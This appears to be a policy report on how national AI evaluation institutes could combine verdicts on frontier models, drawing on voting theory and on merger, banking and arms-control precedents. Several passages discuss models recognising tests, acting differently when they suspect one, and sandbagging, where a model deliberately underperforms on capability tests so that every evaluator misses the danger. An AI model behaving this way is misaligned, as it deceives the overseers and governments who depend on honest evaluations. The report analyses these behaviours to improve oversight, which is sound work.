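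In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz also show that a simple majority is the best rule for a committee if members are equally likely to make either kind of error and accepting an untested project would on average bring neither gain nor loss. The example meets neither condition once a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a needless pause. Evaluators miss more often than they raise false alarms, and by then releasing an untested model does more harm than good on average. The theory then favours pausing even when less than a majority of evaluators find that the model has crossed the threshold.

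They also show that the number of approvals a committee should require rises as the committee grows, but more slowly than its membership. The same holds for findings of danger. If a panel grows from five evaluators to ten and one finding still suffices, the false-alarm rate rises from 22.6% to 40%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, the best number of findings to require rises from two to four as the panel grows. Requiring four of ten lowers the false-alarm and miss rates to about 0.1% each.

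In principle, adding evaluators can make errors as rare as desired. Sah (1991) describes an engineering theorem by which unreliable components can form a completely reliable system, but notes that this takes an infinite number of them. Governments have only a handful of evaluators, and each additional one helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the others'.

### Errors that evaluators share

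Independence is probably the least realistic assumption in the example. Suppose the five evaluators judge independently in half of all cases and, in the other half, all return the same verdict, with a single evaluator's error rates. The one-finding rule then misses half of 20% plus half of 0.03%, or 10.0% of dangerous models. The two-finding rule misses 10.3% and the majority rule 12.9%. If the developer pauses only when an evaluator reports a problem, no choice of *k* can bring misses below 10%.

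The shared cases affect all three rules equally, so they don't change how much worse a miss must be than a needless pause for one rule to overtake another. But they raise the chance that a model cleared by all five evaluators is dangerous from 1 in 22,000 to about 1.3%. Pausing every model without testing becomes the best policy once a miss is about 84 times as bad as a needless pause. The example is crude, because real evaluators share some errors and not others, but it shows that a unanimous all-clear may be weak evidence of safety.

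There is no published measurement of how often the institutes make the same mistakes, but researchers have measured this for AI models that grade other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the average correlation between graders' errors, *ρ*, into an effective number of independent graders:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Their ten open-weight graders, five models with two prompt styles each, had a correlation of 0.21 and provided as much information as 3.5 independent graders. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent graders. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. In the example with shared verdicts, the correlation is 0.5, so five evaluators provide as much information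 as 1.7 independent ones.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding weaker open-weight graders to six frontier graders doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same data, the majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was still the most accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed group. A panel therefore shouldn't admit poor evaluators just because they are different from the others.

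The result is still relevant to governments because some institutes use AI models as graders, as they did in the network's exercise on agents. Two institutes that choose graders from different companies may think they have two independent opinions when they have little more than one. Using a different type of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to be wrong in the same places.

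Institutes that share tools can also share errors, because a fault in a common test can mislead all of them at once. The British AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has published an open-source framework for evaluations. NIST (2026) reports that the international network has reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation. In the 2024 pilot, the teams discovered the error in Singapore's program because the other two teams had used different code.

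Evaluators can also all miss the same capability if none of them has thought of the right method. In an old example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo originally succeeded 5% of the time on a test of whether it could exploit a type of software flaw. Another team then gave it better tools and instructions, and its success rate rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Five institutes using the original set-up would have agreed on an estimate that was far too low.

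A model that recognises tests may cause every evaluator to make the same error. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including two researchers from the UK institute, asked twelve models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did better than its predecessors. The experiment measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or change their behaviour.

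Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it made at most a small difference to their answers.

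Most of this research is about whether models behave safely. For capability thresholds, the greater worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous ability. Li and colleagues cite work on this behavior. A model that sandbags would probably do so for every evaluator, and they would all miss the danger. There is no similar reason to expect evaluators to raise false alarms together, so their errors are likely to be more closely correlated for dangerous models than for harmless ones.

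Counting findings differently can't solve this problem. At least one evaluator needs a different kind of evidence, such as evidence from examining the model's internal workings, or the developer needs safeguards that don't depend on the test result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case that relies on such safeguards, on the grounds that deliberate underperformance would put "an unmeasurable error" into every statement about capability.

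### Weighting evaluators by accuracy

So far every evaluator's vote has counted equally, but some evaluators may be much better than others. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much weight each opinion should get. If experts have the same aim, judge independently and are right with known probabilities, the best rule is a weighted majority. An expert who is right with probability *q* gets the weight ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. An evaluator who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one who is right 50% of the time gets zero, because its verdicts are no better than coin tosses.

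*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) extends the rule to cases where one outcome is more likely beforehand or one mistake is worse than the other. In this report's terms, the panel adds the weights of the evaluators who report a crossing, subtracts the weights of those who don't, and then adds ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and ln(*M* / *F*). The developer pauses if the total is above zero.

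Suppose one evaluator on a panel is right 95% of the time and two are right 80% of the time. The best one clears the model and the other two report a crossing. The weights alone sum to −0.17 (1.39 + 1.39 − 2.94, with each term rounded), so the model would be narrowly cleared. With *p* at 10% and a miss counted as 50 times as bad as a needless pause, the two extra terms add 1.71. The total is then positive, and the developer has to pause.

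Under the same theorem, a single expert should decide alone only when its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, plus any net bias from the two extra terms. A home evaluator at 95%, with a weight of 2.94, would outweigh four foreign ones at 60%, whose weights add up to 1.62, but not four at 70%, whose weights add up to 3.39. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the four at 60% could together overrule the home evaluator's clearance, because their 1.62 plus the net bias of 1.71 is more than 2.94. Accuracy can therefore justify the home-country rule only if the home evaluator is far more accurate than the others.

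Nitzan and Paroush assume that an expert is equally accurate whether or not the danger is real. That assumption fails for evaluators who miss 20% of dangerous models but raise false alarms on only 5% of harmless ones. Their reports of a crossing should get a weight of ln(0.80 / 0.05), or 2.77, and their clearances a weight of ln(0.95 / 0.20), or 1.56. One report of a crossing therefore outweighs one clearance but not two.

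Shared errors are a bigger problem, because if two evaluators always make the same mistakes, adding both weights counts one opinion twice. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* identifies the best rule for one class of dependence, but to use it, governments would first have to know how the evaluators' errors are related. They would also have to agree on a score for each institute, and no government is likely to accept a low score for its own institute without strong evidence.

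### Whether any institute publishes its error rates

No national institute is known to publish how often its verdicts are false alarms or misses. They mostly publish scores. The British AI Security Institute, for example, reports how models compare with PhD-level experts on chemistry and biology tasks. When Raconteur profiled it, the institute had evaluated 22 models but published only two detailed evaluations.

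Draft US guidance from CAISI recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov, and NIST has compared statistical methods for estimating accuracy, using 22 models and three benchmarks. These margins of error don't measure how often a verdict is wrong, because they leave out differences in method, such as the prompt differences that changed the reading scores in the 2024 pilot.

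Error rates for verdicts are hard to measure because nobody knows for certain what a model can do. An evaluator may learn that it missed an ability if somebody later elicits it, but it can rarely prove that an alarm was false. Institutes could address this by testing trial models whose abilities the organisers know in advance. Researchers already train models with hidden objectives or knowledge to study them. If every institute tested the same set without conferring, the organisers could measure how often each one errs and how often several err on the same model.

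Measuring an institute's false-alarm rate precisely would require a large test set. Even if an institute correctly judged 22 harmless models in a row, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. If five independent evaluators each had that rate, the one-finding rule would pause about half of all harmless models.

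## The strictest finding prevails

Under the strictest-finding rule, the most severe verdict binds everybody until the evaluator that filed it withdraws it. In the earlier example, with verdicts of 2, 1 and 0, the British evaluator's 2 pauses both training and release. If that evaluator retests the model and withdraws its verdict, training can resume, but release stays paused because the European evaluator's 1 is now the strictest. The American evaluator can only try to persuade the other two.

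Any evaluator on the panel can therefore block a model. A government that wants to protect a domestic company needs every other evaluator to clear the model too.

### Why the rule can arise without an agreement

This rule can apply even if nobody adopts it. If several governments can each stop a project, and the project can't go ahead in one country while stopped in another, one refusal is enough to end it.

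A training run can't be stopped for one country and continued for another. But if a released model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off for users in one country. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model's access to the EU market. Europeans could therefore go without a model that Americans use, and the two governments would not need a common rule. An open-weight release is closer to a training run, because a government can't reliably keep out a file that anyone abroad can download and pass on.

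Foreign governments usually have no direct power over a training run, but they can threaten the developer's sales. Competition authorities have shown that this kind of pressure can work on companies based abroad.

### Two mergers that one authority blocked

General Electric and Honeywell, both American companies, agreed in October 2000 that GE would buy Honeywell. The US Justice Department insisted on some changes and then concluded that the deal would help competition and consumers, according to its *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Charles A. James on the EU's Decision* (2001). Canada and nearly a dozen other jurisdictions also approved the deal, according to General Electric (2001). But the European Commission prohibited the $42 billion deal on 3 July 2001. European Sources Online's *EU prohibits US merger, July 2001* (2001) reports that the Commission found the merger would have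 created or strengthened dominant positions in several markets, and that GE's proposed remedies did not go far enough.

The European Commission had authority over the proposed merger of two American companies, GE and Honeywell, because of their sales. Its decision noted that they had a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and that each sold more than €250 million a year in the European Community (European Commission, 2001). GE could not leave Europe out of the purchase, so the Commission's refusal outweighed about a dozen approvals.

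Mario Monti, the EU's competition commissioner, acknowledged that European and American authorities had never before examined the same facts about the same market and reached opposite conclusions, according to Security Sales & Integration's *European Union Blocks $43 Billion GE-Honeywell Deal* (2001). An EU court later upheld the ban on the merger. *Europees Hof bevestigt verbod op fusie tussen General Electric en Honeywell* reports that the judges agreed the merger would have harmed competition in engines for corporate jets and in small marine gas turbines, but rejected some of the Commission's arguments about combining companies that supply each other or sell different products. The stricter verdict had bound both companies even though some of its reasoning was faulty.

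Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard on 26 April 2023, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Activision Blizzard merger inquiry*. It feared the deal would harm competition in cloud gaming, where players stream games from remote servers. The European Commission cleared the deal on 15 May, according to CRA's *CMA announces it will clear Microsoft’s acquisition of Activision Blizzard*, but Microsoft still could not complete it.

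Microsoft had offered to license Activision's games to rival streaming services. Macfarlanes, a law firm, lists three reasons the CMA rejected the offer. The licence covered games that players bought outright but not subscription services, it was not open enough to providers that did not use Windows, and it would have fixed terms that competition should have shaped. In August the companies proposed giving Ubisoft, a French publisher, the rights to stream Activision's games outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for 15 years. The CMA cleared this version on 13 October, and the companies completed the deal the same day, according to Burges Salmon.

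The companies divided the streaming rights by territory, but they drew the line around the European Economic Area rather than Britain alone, so the British objection decided who would hold the rights in every country outside that area. A developer could make a similar offer to a strict AI evaluator, for example by removing a dangerous ability from the model and submitting it for another test. Stronger safeguards could also end the pause, although the finding about the model's ability would stand.

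Two large companies can't merge in secret, but a developer could keep training a model without telling a foreign government. That government's evaluator couldn't file a finding on the model because it wouldn't know the model existed.

### How bank regulators treat conflicting ratings

Banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. The amount depends on a percentage called a risk weight, which some regulators let banks base on ratings from outside agencies. When the agencies disagree, the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, in the version that took effect in December 2019, requires a bank with two ratings to apply the higher risk weight, as under the strictest-finding rule. A bank with three or more ratings must apply the higher of the two lowest risk weights.

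Suppose three agencies' ratings lead to risk weights of 20%, 50% and 150%. The strictest-finding rule would give 150%, but the Basel rule gives 50%, and would do so even if the third agency's rating were worse. One agency therefore can't raise the result above what a second agency supports. The Basel rule gives 1 for the verdicts of 2, 1 and 0 in the AI example, so the developer pauses release but continues training.

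The softening gets stronger as the number of ratings grows. With yes-or-no findings, the Basel rule pauses a model only if all evaluators but one report a crossing (one of two, two of three, or four of five). If each evaluator misses 20% of dangerous models, as assumed earlier, requiring four of five would miss 26% of them, which is worse than relying on a single evaluator.

This may be tolerable for banks, because a bank holds many loans and some of the errors average out. But there are few frontier models, and missing one dangerous model could be catastrophic. Governments that want to stop one outlier from binding everybody would do better to set aside the most severe verdict and apply the next most severe. On a panel of three, this gives the same result as the Basel rule. On a panel of five, it requires two evaluators to find that a model has crossed the threshold, and would miss only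 0.67% of dangerous models.

The Basel Committee also restricts which agencies' ratings count. An agency should be free of political and economic pressure that could influence its ratings, must have tested its method against past data, and should publish how often borrowers in each rating category defaulted. National AI evaluators don't publish anything comparable about their verdicts.

### When a false finding pays

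A veto is also useful to a government that isn't worried about safety. Suppose a state's evaluator has tested a rival country's model and found nothing wrong. The state would gain *G* if the model were paused anyway, perhaps because its own companies could catch up. Filing a false finding carries an expected penalty *C*, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of being exposed. The finding brings the gain only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome given what the others found. The state profits from filing when:

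*G* × (chance of being pivotal) > *C*

Under the strictest-finding rule, a false finding changes the panel's result if no other evaluator reports a crossing. On a panel of five whose other four members are honest and each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of this is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Under majority rule, a false finding changes the result only if exactly two of the other four mistakenly report a crossing, which has a probability of 1.4%. The table uses invented payoffs, *G* = 10 and *C* = 6, for illustration.

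| Findings needed for a pause | Chance of being pivotal | Expected gain | Does the state file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five (strictest finding) | 81% | 8.1 | Yes |
| Two of five | 17% | 1.7 | No |
| Three of five (majority) | 1.4% | 0.14 | No |

The expected penalty needed to deter the state is about 60 times as large under the strictest-finding rule as under majority rule. A larger panel doesn't help much, because with ten evaluators the state still has a 63% chance of being pivotal, and twice as many states have a veto to misuse. Requiring a second finding helps a lot against one dishonest state, but two allies could still file false findings together.

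Penalties are hard to impose because an outsider can rarely prove that an alarm was false. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 81, or eight times what the state stood to gain. The Basel Committee faced a milder version of this problem. It warned that a rating agency might issue unsolicited ratings to press companies into requesting one, and it told supervisors to consider withdrawing recognition from an agency that did so. An evaluator caught inventing a finding could similarly lose its place on the panel.

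Graded verdicts also let a state exaggerate. Suppose a model has reached High and all the evaluators know it. If the others report honestly, a state that files Critical will almost certainly decide the outcome, turning a release pause into a training pause. It is also less likely to be caught, because the evidence shows that the model is dangerous and the dispute is only about how dangerous.

Only the state that filed a finding can lift it, so that state could also offer to withdraw it in return for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. Fear of retaliation should restrain states that have their own frontier developers, since rivals can file findings too, but it does little to restrain states that have none.

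### How people receive findings about a rival's model

No evaluator has yet had such a veto, but CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The American government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate them and to assess the state of international competition in AI. The commercial stakes are high. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing spent a week in July 2026 arguing about whose models other countries should use.

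In September 2025 CAISI released its first large comparison, which tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens with these results and a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, a software developer, called the evaluation a "political hit piece" and said there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the models.

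Suspicion continued even when CAISI took more care over its method. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026, and its own figures put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI placed it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained the model on them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* nevertheless remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasted CAISI's account of a widening gap between the two countries with an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

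In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing programs that exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, against an average of 76% for the leading American models. On a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported these results without commenting on the testers' motives. Two articles in one outlet are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people trust a finding more when a second country has signed it. A British signature might not reassure Beijing, since Britain is an American ally.

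All these evaluations found that Chinese models trailed American ones. A government that wants to advertise its own country's lead has reason to understate a rival's abilities, but one that wants to misuse a veto would overstate them. We therefore can't learn from these evaluations whether CAISI would exaggerate a danger, although they show that some readers will suspect it of political motives whatever it finds.

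The Kimi K3 assessment came closest to a finding that could have led to a pause. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), this indicates that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access. A strict evaluator might have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. The institutes published on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. If China had joined the agreement, either institute could have halted that release with a finding of High under the strictest-finding rule.

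China's public objections suggest how it might have responded. In a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry rejected American claims that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the output of American models. The ministry was defending a company against investigations and sanctions the United States had threatened, not disputing a test score. Under the strictest-finding rule, a bad score could itself lead to a penalty, so Beijing would have much more reason to dispute it.

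CAISI's independence is also in doubt. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the centre, now renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its assessments, and its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. If this is right, the centre would have difficulty meeting the Basel Committee's condition on political pressure, and other governments would have good reason to resist being bound by its findings.

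### What developers would do

A developer that faces a strict evaluator can meet its standard or leave its market. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year worldwide, including $10 billion from the EU and $1 billion from a smaller country with an equally strict evaluator. Pausing a training run would cost it $3 billion. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, which here is $1.5 billion, less than the pause would cost. The company would probably pause if the EU threatened to bar it from the market for a year, because it would lose $10 billion in revenue. If only the smaller country demanded the pause, the company would leave that market, because it would lose only $1 billion a year.

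Without an agreement, the strictest finding from a market too large to abandon prevails. The EU has not yet shown how strictly it would enforce such a finding. In November 2026 its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). An agreement would give small states' findings more force, because all members would enforce a finding by any one of them. The developer could then avoid enforcement only by giving up every member's market or by moving to a country outside the agreement.

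A developer can build to the strictest standard only if it knows that standard in advance, as it would with a published definition such as a fixed number of steps on a simulated network. If an evaluator instead decides case by case how much risk to accept, the developer can't plan for the decision and may prefer to keep its models away from that evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic were already reported in September 2026 to be withholding new models from the British institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

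### Whether one cautious state would govern everyone

Critics can say the rule lets the most nervous government on the panel make policy for the whole world. The best reply is that somebody's tolerance of risk has to govern everyone when an action's risks can't be confined to the countries that accept them. If the home country decides, its tolerance applies to everyone, and people elsewhere could die in a pandemic they had no say in risking.

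A needless pause and a missed crossing harm some states more than others, so both sides have a point. Suppose a needless pause does the world 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 50. By the formula for risk tolerance given earlier, the world as a whole should want a pause once the probability of a crossing exceeds about 2%. The developer's home state bears 60% of the harm from a needless pause but only 5% of the harm from a missed crossing, so if it considers only its own interests, it will wait until the probability reaches 19%. A state with no AI industry bears 1% of the harm from a needless pause and 5% of the harm from a missed crossing, so by the same reasoning it will want a pause at 0.4%.

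The home state is too slow to act, while the bystander is too quick. The strictest-finding rule puts the bystander in charge, which is the smaller mistake if misses do as much harm as many people fear. Making the bystander pay part of the cost of the pauses it causes could correct its bias. If its share of that cost also came to 5%, it would want a pause at about 2%, like the world as a whole. A state that had to pay only when it withdrew a finding would be slow to withdraw one. A charge for every month of the pause avoids that problem but would discourage some justified findings.

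Merger control offers some reassurance that authorities with a veto need not use it constantly. The GE case was the first time the EU had blocked a merger that the United States had approved. But competition authorities have to publish reasons, and judges can overturn their decisions, which discourages them from inventing objections. The restraint also may not have lasted. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2023) took the Activision case as a sign that the British and European authorities were increasingly diverging.

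The countries with the leading developers have the most to lose from such a rule, because it would give every other member a veto over one of their most valuable industries. They might accept it for a narrower purpose, such as Critical findings about biological weapons. Failing to detect a dangerous capability there could kill people in every member state, and a rival would find it hard to justify a false alarm to the other evaluators.

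## A majority of institutes decides

Majority rule removes the veto that each evaluator has under the strictest-finding rule. On a panel of five, an evaluator that reports a crossing needs two others to agree before the developer must pause, and a home evaluator that wants to shield its own country's model needs two others to clear it.

### Who votes and how many votes it takes

Governments would first have to decide whether they or their AI institutes vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions but is not in force, governments would vote on what to do. The treaty's technical staff would collect and analyse monitoring data but would have no power to state whether a country had broken the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. Letting AI institutes vote would give the decision to the people who tested the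 model, but this gains little if an institute takes orders from its government.

The European Union complicates a majority vote because the ten-member network of institutes includes both the EU and France, so France has its own seat and a share in another. If all 27 EU countries voted separately, they could outvote the eight members from outside the EU. Giving one vote to each body that runs its own tests would avoid this, and France would then keep its vote only if it tested models separately from the EU AI Office.

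The quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, can matter as much as the majority required. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) sets the quorum for its full conference at more than half of the member states. If the conference can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide it. On a panel of ten, these rules would let six evaluators meet and four of them bind everyone. The treaty's Executive Council instead counts votes against its whole membership, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

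An even-sized panel's error rates depend on how it counts ties. Suppose four evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous models and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, as in the earlier example. If a two-two split counts as not crossing the threshold, the panel misses 18% of dangerous models. If it counts as crossing, the panel misses only 2.7%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 0.05% to 1.4%. Counting ties as crossing is better unless false alarms do much more harm than misses or dangerous models are very rare.

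Requiring a larger majority makes misses more common. With ten such evaluators, a simple majority of six misses 3.3% of dangerous models, but a two-thirds majority, which takes seven votes, misses 12%. Large majorities make sense when it is safe to leave things as they are, but here that may mean releasing a dangerous model.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives its two conditions. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and whether one voter is right must be independent of whether the others are. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups,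 to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

If each evaluator is right 70% of the time, for example, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. But if evaluators do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

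The theorem concerns how often verdicts are right, which is a sensible measure only if a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful. Suppose again that one model in ten has crossed the threshold. An evaluator that clears every model without testing it is right 90% of the time, so it meets Condorcet's accuracy condition. But a panel of such evaluators would miss every model that has crossed the threshold.

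A later version of the theorem deals with this by requiring evaluators to do better than chance on dangerous models and on harmless ones separately. The evaluators in the earlier example meet this requirement, since they judge 80% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones correctly. Nobody knows whether real evaluators would meet it, because no national institute is known to publish its error rates.

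Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but doesn't make their errors independent, because they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Sharing test software can make institutes' errors dependent in the same way.

Restricting the theorem to cases where these common influences are the same may make voters' errors independent, but in some of those cases the evidence will mislead nearly everyone, and the voters will do worse than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and they reject the conclusion that a huge group is infallible.

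Suppose that one in five dangerous models deliberately underperforms on tests, and that each evaluator detects 30% of those models and 90% of the rest. A majority of five evaluators then detects 83% of dangerous models, while a majority of 25 detects only 80%. The larger panel catches almost all the models that don't underperform, but clears almost all those that do.

### When weak testers outvote a strong one

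Differences in skill can make majority rule worse than relying on the best evaluator. Suppose one institute is good at elicitation and detects 90% of dangerous models, while the other four detect 30% each. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the five detects only 32%. Adding four more weak institutes lowers this to 18%.

A vote gives every result the same weight. But one sound test that brings out an ability is stronger evidence than four that fail to, because the failures may only reflect worse prompts or less effort. In the earlier reading-test example, the British and Singaporean teams would have outvoted the American one.

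The size of the mistake depends on how good the dissenters are. Assume all five institutes raise false alarms on 5% of harmless models. If the strong institute reports a crossing and the four weak ones clear the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 10% to 37%. Majority rule still lets the developer release it, which is the wrong choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With the five equally good evaluators in the earlier example, the probability after the same four-to-one vote was only 0.35%.

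The panel could therefore require institutes to try to reproduce the positive result before voting to clear the model. The votes would no longer be independent, but the weak institutes would base their votes on the best available test instead of their own tests.

### Two arms-control rules with opposite defaults

A majority requirement also has different effects depending on whether votes are needed to start an action or to stop it. Arms-control negotiators have tried both kinds of requirement for inspections.

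Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all members of the Executive Council vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, according to the think tank FDD (2021), so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and 11 members can ensure it goes ahead by not voting against it.

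The Council needs that many votes only to stop a challenge inspection. Matters of substance usually require two-thirds and procedural matters a simple majority, according to *Executive Council*, from the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention. In practice, the members have generally worked by consensus.

Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, an on-site inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members voted for it. The council would have to decide within 96 hours, and the two states concerned could join the discussion but not vote. An evenly split council would block an inspection under this treaty but allow one under the chemical convention.

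The default was one of the last points the nuclear negotiators settled. The United States wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority voted to stop it. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel, among others, feared harassment or spying and wanted a "green light" system, in which an inspection would need two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes. The Americans replied that the delays would give a cheat time to destroy evidence. The chairman proposed a green light by simple majority, which China rejected. The United States accepted a requirement of 30 votes after direct talks with China in August 1996, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

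Both systems could be adapted for a pause. Suppose one evaluator on a panel of five reports that a model has crossed the threshold, and neither that evaluator nor the home evaluator may vote, which leaves three voters. Three-quarters of three rounds up to three, so under the chemical rule the pause stays in place unless all three vote against it. The nuclear rule requires 30 votes out of 51, or about 59%. For a panel of five, that also rounds up to three, so all three must vote for the pause. The table uses the error rates from the earlier example and assumes that nobody abstains.

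| Model for the rule | When the developer pauses | Chance of a pause if the model is dangerous | Chance of a pause if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention | Unless all three vote against | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Nuclear treaty | Only if all three vote for | 51.2% | 0.01% |

The chemical version works like the rule requiring two findings, which did well in the earlier comparison. An unsure evaluator that abstains keeps the pause in place under the chemical version but prevents it under the nuclear version.

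However, an inspection is meant to find out what happened, while a pause imposes its main burden before anyone knows whether the model crossed the threshold. The vote under the chemical convention decides only whether a request deserves an inspection, not whether anyone is guilty. The convention's default is therefore easier to defend for a short pause while other evaluators repeat the test than for an indefinite one.

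The nuclear treaty changes its default once an inspection has begun. The inspectors report within 25 days and continue unless 26 members, a majority of the whole Council, vote to stop them. Under a similar rule, a developer's pause would continue unless a majority of institutes voted to end it. Abstentions alone could not end it, as they could if the pause needed a majority to renew it.

Australia proposed a different compromise, which the negotiators didn't adopt. An inspection request based on data from the treaty's own monitoring network would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council objected, while one based only on a country's own intelligence would need two-thirds in favour. For AI, a result that other institutes could reproduce might start a pause by default, while a finding based on secret evidence would need a majority. This would let a country act on secret information without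 forcing the others to trust that information.

### Blocs, new members and copied verdicts

Three allied states on a panel of five can decide every verdict if they vote together. If they choose their common position by majority vote, two of them can decide for all five, even if the other three, including the outvoted ally, disagree.

States that lose a vote have reason to add allies to the panel. If the panel grows from five to seven and both new members side with the former minority, that side wins four to three, even if no institute's test results change. China would face this problem from the start if it joined the present network, because it would have one vote in eleven on a panel that includes the United States and several American allies.

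In 2020, before choosing a new head, members of the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty argued over which states could vote. States with large unpaid contributions could not, and 29 of them asked for an exception. Granting it could affect who led the organisation. An African proposal to let all 29 vote failed by 35 votes to 42, with 12 abstentions, and Russia proposed restoring the vote to 15 of them, according to Arms Control Today's *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (2020).

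The treaty limits such manoeuvres on its Executive Council by fixing the number of seats for each region, from seven for Eastern Europe to ten each for Africa and for North America and Western Europe. A new member state can compete for a seat but doesn't add one. Each region must also fill at least a third of its seats based on members' nuclear capabilities, which can include monitoring facilities, expertise and contributions to the budget. An AI panel could similarly fix its size and reserve some seats for institutes that have shown they can elicit dangerous abilities from models. Governments would still have to negotiate the first allocation, each knowing which seats would help it.

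Weak institutes can also copy strong ones. In the example with one strong institute and four weak ones, copying raises the share of dangerous models the panel detects from 32% to 90%. It also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.12% to 5%, because the panel repeats every mistake the strong institute makes. The five votes would look like broad agreement even though only one institute had tested the model.

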